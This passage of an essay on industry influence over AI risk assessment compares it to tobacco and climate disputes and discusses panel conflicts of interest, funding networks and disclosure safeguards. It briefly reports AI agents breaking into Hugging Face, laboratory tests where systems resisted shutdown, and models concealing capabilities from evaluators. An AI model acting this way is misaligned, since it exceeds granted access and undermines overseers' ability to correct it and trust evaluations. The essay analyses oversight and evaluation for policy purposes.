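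A government can also weaken an assessment by withholding the evidence. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finished a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the most advanced models but did not release it. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others thought the arrangement might bring the centre more prominence and money. Either is possible, but without published reports, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have changed the findings.

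### How far the comparison with tobacco holds

Cigarette companies couldn't prevent outsiders from studying smokers. Epidemiologists asked people what they smoked and counted how many died, and they had established the link with lung cancer before the industry set up its council. AI companies have much more control over the evidence. The United Nations panel wrote that developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. It concluded that, without independent testing, confidence in the systems' safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

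A company in that position has less need for a counter-assessment. It can decline to run a test that might produce unwelcome results, or run it and publish only some of them. Glyphosate is a closer comparison than tobacco because regulators relied on manufacturers' unpublished studies, though they could at least require those studies and read them.

AI companies also disagree with one another in public, which cigarette companies rarely did. Johnston reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, endorsed developing ways to pace the most advanced AI work. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed the same idea in July 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026), both companies wanted outside safety checks while developing their own private oversight systems.

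An AI company's warnings about the dangers of AI may be sincere and still serve a commercial purpose. DuPont supported limits on CFCs partly because regulation would create a market for its substitutes. A large AI company might similarly prefer rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. Unlike cigarette companies, which had no comparable reason to exaggerate the dangers of smoking, AI companies could therefore sponsor misleading assessments, some that exaggerate the dangers and others that dismiss them.

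The biggest difference from tobacco is that experts disagree about AI risk, whereas by 1964 scientists agreed that smoking causes lung cancer. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. Many others gave a much lower figure. The survey is old by the standards of the field, but Bengio and colleagues still reported wide disagreement in 2026.

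A panel of sceptics would therefore be less misleading on loss of control than on smoking. Koehler's experiment with economists' opinions supports this, since quoting one comment from each side had little effect when the economists really were divided. A sponsored panel would also be harder to tell from honest dissent. Much of the criticism of the UN panel has come from people who want companies held more responsible. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems.

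The disagreement persists partly because the worst outcomes haven't happened. Doctors in 1953 could count deaths from lung cancer, but a loss of control over AI has not caused a catastrophe. The ozone dispute before 1985 was similar to the AI one, because chemists had a theory and forecasts but had not yet measured a large loss of ozone. The UN panel calls this an evidence dilemma, because by the time governments have the evidence they want, it may be too late to act. Asking for more research is often the right response to uncertainty, but the Frank Statement also asked for it, and a delay of a few years could matter more with AI than with tobacco.

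Some evidence about AI risk is arriving sooner than expected. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The breach was far from a full loss of control, but it happened outside the laboratory. The International AI Safety Report, published that February, came too early to cover it.

### The dispute over who pays for the warnings

Critics of AI regulation often describe warnings about AI risk as industry-sponsored. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Digital Journal reports that Sacks also accused the company of keeping Democratic-aligned staff to lobby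 for the Biden administration's AI policies.

Amodei replied that month that Anthropic had supported a California safety law whose main requirements applied only to the largest developers, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because many were its customers. This answers the claim that the law would crush small companies, but it doesn't rule out a commercial motive, since a reputation for safety can attract customers. In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

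Other critics have focused on charities. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, described a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a *New York Post* article on the group's findings. According to the *Post*, the network had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion, and had given more than $611 million to political candidates, AI safety organisations and groups that don't disclose their donors.

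Pixel Envy called the article deceptive. The figures call for caution, because the $611 million is only about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Coefficient Giving also funds work on malaria and farm animal welfare, so its total spending is a poor measure of its spending on AI. Still, $611 million is a large sum, and Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so critics can reasonably ask about his interests.

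In 2023 Politico reported that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had helped fund, through a non-profit called Horizon, fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. He did not say what share of the programme's money still came from the foundation.

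The UN panel has faced two inquiries. In one, published in July 2026 as *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden examined the panel's independence. The panel had named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology sector. But it had not published the amounts, any conditions or the members' own interests. Tucker and colleagues said these omissions were not evidence of capture and that they did not doubt the members' integrity.

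They also pointed out that the panel criticised developers for assessing their own systems but relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. They asked why it gave more attention to catastrophic risk than to the harms that existing systems cause, an emphasis that matched the research interests of some prominent members. The panel may have had good reasons, but did not explain how it ranked the topics.

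*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". Such ties do not show which way a member would be biased, because someone with a stake in an AI company could lose money from strict regulation or gain from rules that held back its competitors.

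Some members also work for companies the panel assesses. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) identifies one as a senior director at Google DeepMind and another as a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory. The UN says that members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. That promise does not cover salaries or shares, which could affect a member's judgement without any instructions.

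None of this shows that the warnings are false. People who distrust Coefficient Giving can repeat the laboratory tests in which systems resisted shutdown, if they can get access to the models. A donor's interests matter more for an organisation's forecasts, because readers have fewer ways to check them.

### Reviews written by AI

Until recently, a long review was expensive to produce. The Heartland Institute, for example, had to pay a team of scientists to work on its climate volumes. An AI model can now draft a document of similar length in hours, with headings, references and a summary for policymakers.

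An early example was *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO2-Global Warming Hypothesis* (2025), which named Grok 3, an AI model from xAI, as its first author and disputed the finding that human emissions are the main cause of global warming. One human co-author, David Legates, had been a lead author of the Heartland panel's volume on fossil fuels. Another, Willie Soon, was a long-standing critic of mainstream climate science.

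People chose the paper's question, guided the drafting and decided to publish the result, though putting a machine's name first could make the paper look free of career or political interests. A language model will usually produce arguments for whatever position its user requests. The United Nations panel explains that these models produce fluent text more easily than accurate text, because many changes to a true sentence make it false but leave it grammatical.

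A sponsor could also use AI to overwhelm an official review. The IPCC publishes its authors' answers to comments, and EPA staff had to respond to people who cited the Heartland reports. If one consultant can submit thousands of detailed objections, reviewers could spend months looking for the few that matter. Reviewers can use AI too, but they still need to check the answers before signing them. The UN panel cites evidence that AI has cut the work of screening scientific literature by roughly 60% in some settings.

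Reviews of AI risk have an additional problem, because the industry under review makes the tools that reviewers may use to write them. The UN panel cites evidence that language models reflect the ideology of their creators. A scientist with no ties to industry could ask a company's model to summarise the research on that company's products and not notice that the summary slightly favours them. Comparing summaries from several companies' models would help, although the models might share the same bias.

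Text is now easier to produce, so length is a poorer sign of quality than it used to be. Readers will have to rely more on whether identifiable people with relevant expertise have checked the references and will take responsibility for mistakes.

### Safeguards

Disclosure is the easiest improvement to make. Tucker and colleagues compared three existing disclosure systems. The European Medicines Agency publishes experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a committee review declarations in confidence. They recommended detailed public declarations for every member of the UN panel. They followed their own advice by disclosing that one of them had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and their publisher disclosed funding from the Omidyar Network.

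Declarations work only if they are true. Monsanto's panel published statements about the company's role that later proved false, and outsiders learned this only through a lawsuit. Tucker and colleagues therefore also wanted a standing committee that could exclude members from decisions in which they have an interest. The UN panel may need to write such rules itself. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments could not agree on detailed principles for it and passed a vague resolution, whereas the IPCC's member states decide its conflict-of-interest rules.

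A balanced panel is harder to assemble in AI than in climate science because so many specialists work for AI companies. Excluding all of them would leave a panel short of people who have trained the largest models. United Nations University (2025) advised scientific panels to draw on private-sector knowledge in ways that avoid conflicts of interest. A practical way to do this is to adopt IARC's category of invited specialist, which would let a panel consult company experts without giving them a part in the evaluation.

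Balance also means including people who disagree about the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan's work on the International AI Safety Report makes it harder to claim that its organisers shut sceptics out. The UN panel presented a "broad consensus" and said only that members did not necessarily endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues recommended setting out competing views and the evidence for each. This would give sceptics less reason to start their own panel, although a minority opinion would not satisfy a sponsor who wanted a different conclusion.

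Outside access to models would do most to reduce the companies' control of the evidence. The UN panel compared AI with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess. To check whether a model's answers conceal some of its capabilities, evaluators may need to examine its internal workings too, and for closed models they can do this only if the developer gives them access. Companies have legitimate concerns about theft and the misuse of dangerous capabilities. The Health Effects Institute solved a comparable problem with confidential medical records by giving an independent team access under strict conditions.

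It also matters who chooses the evaluators. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Bringing in outsiders was better than investigating alone, and nothing suggests that Redwood was lenient. But a company that picks its own investigators can pick different ones next time. A regulator could prevent this by keeping a list of qualified organisations and assigning one to each case.

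Redwood's grant also illustrates how closely funding for independent scrutiny is tied to the industry's success. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Donors whose fortunes depend on AI companies might fund excellent research and never interfere, but much of the money for checking those companies could disappear if their value collapsed.

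Public funding would reduce that dependence. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and OpenAI and others have asked for it to get more. A levy on AI companies would also provide arm's-length funding if it were paid into a fund they did not control. For the UN panel, Tucker and colleagues suggested pooling contributions so that no single government pays for a particular piece of work.

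A larger budget alone would not solve CAISSI's problem, because CAISSI could still keep its results secret. Congress could require it to publish every result, as the Health Effects Institute must, except for details that would help someone carry out an attack.
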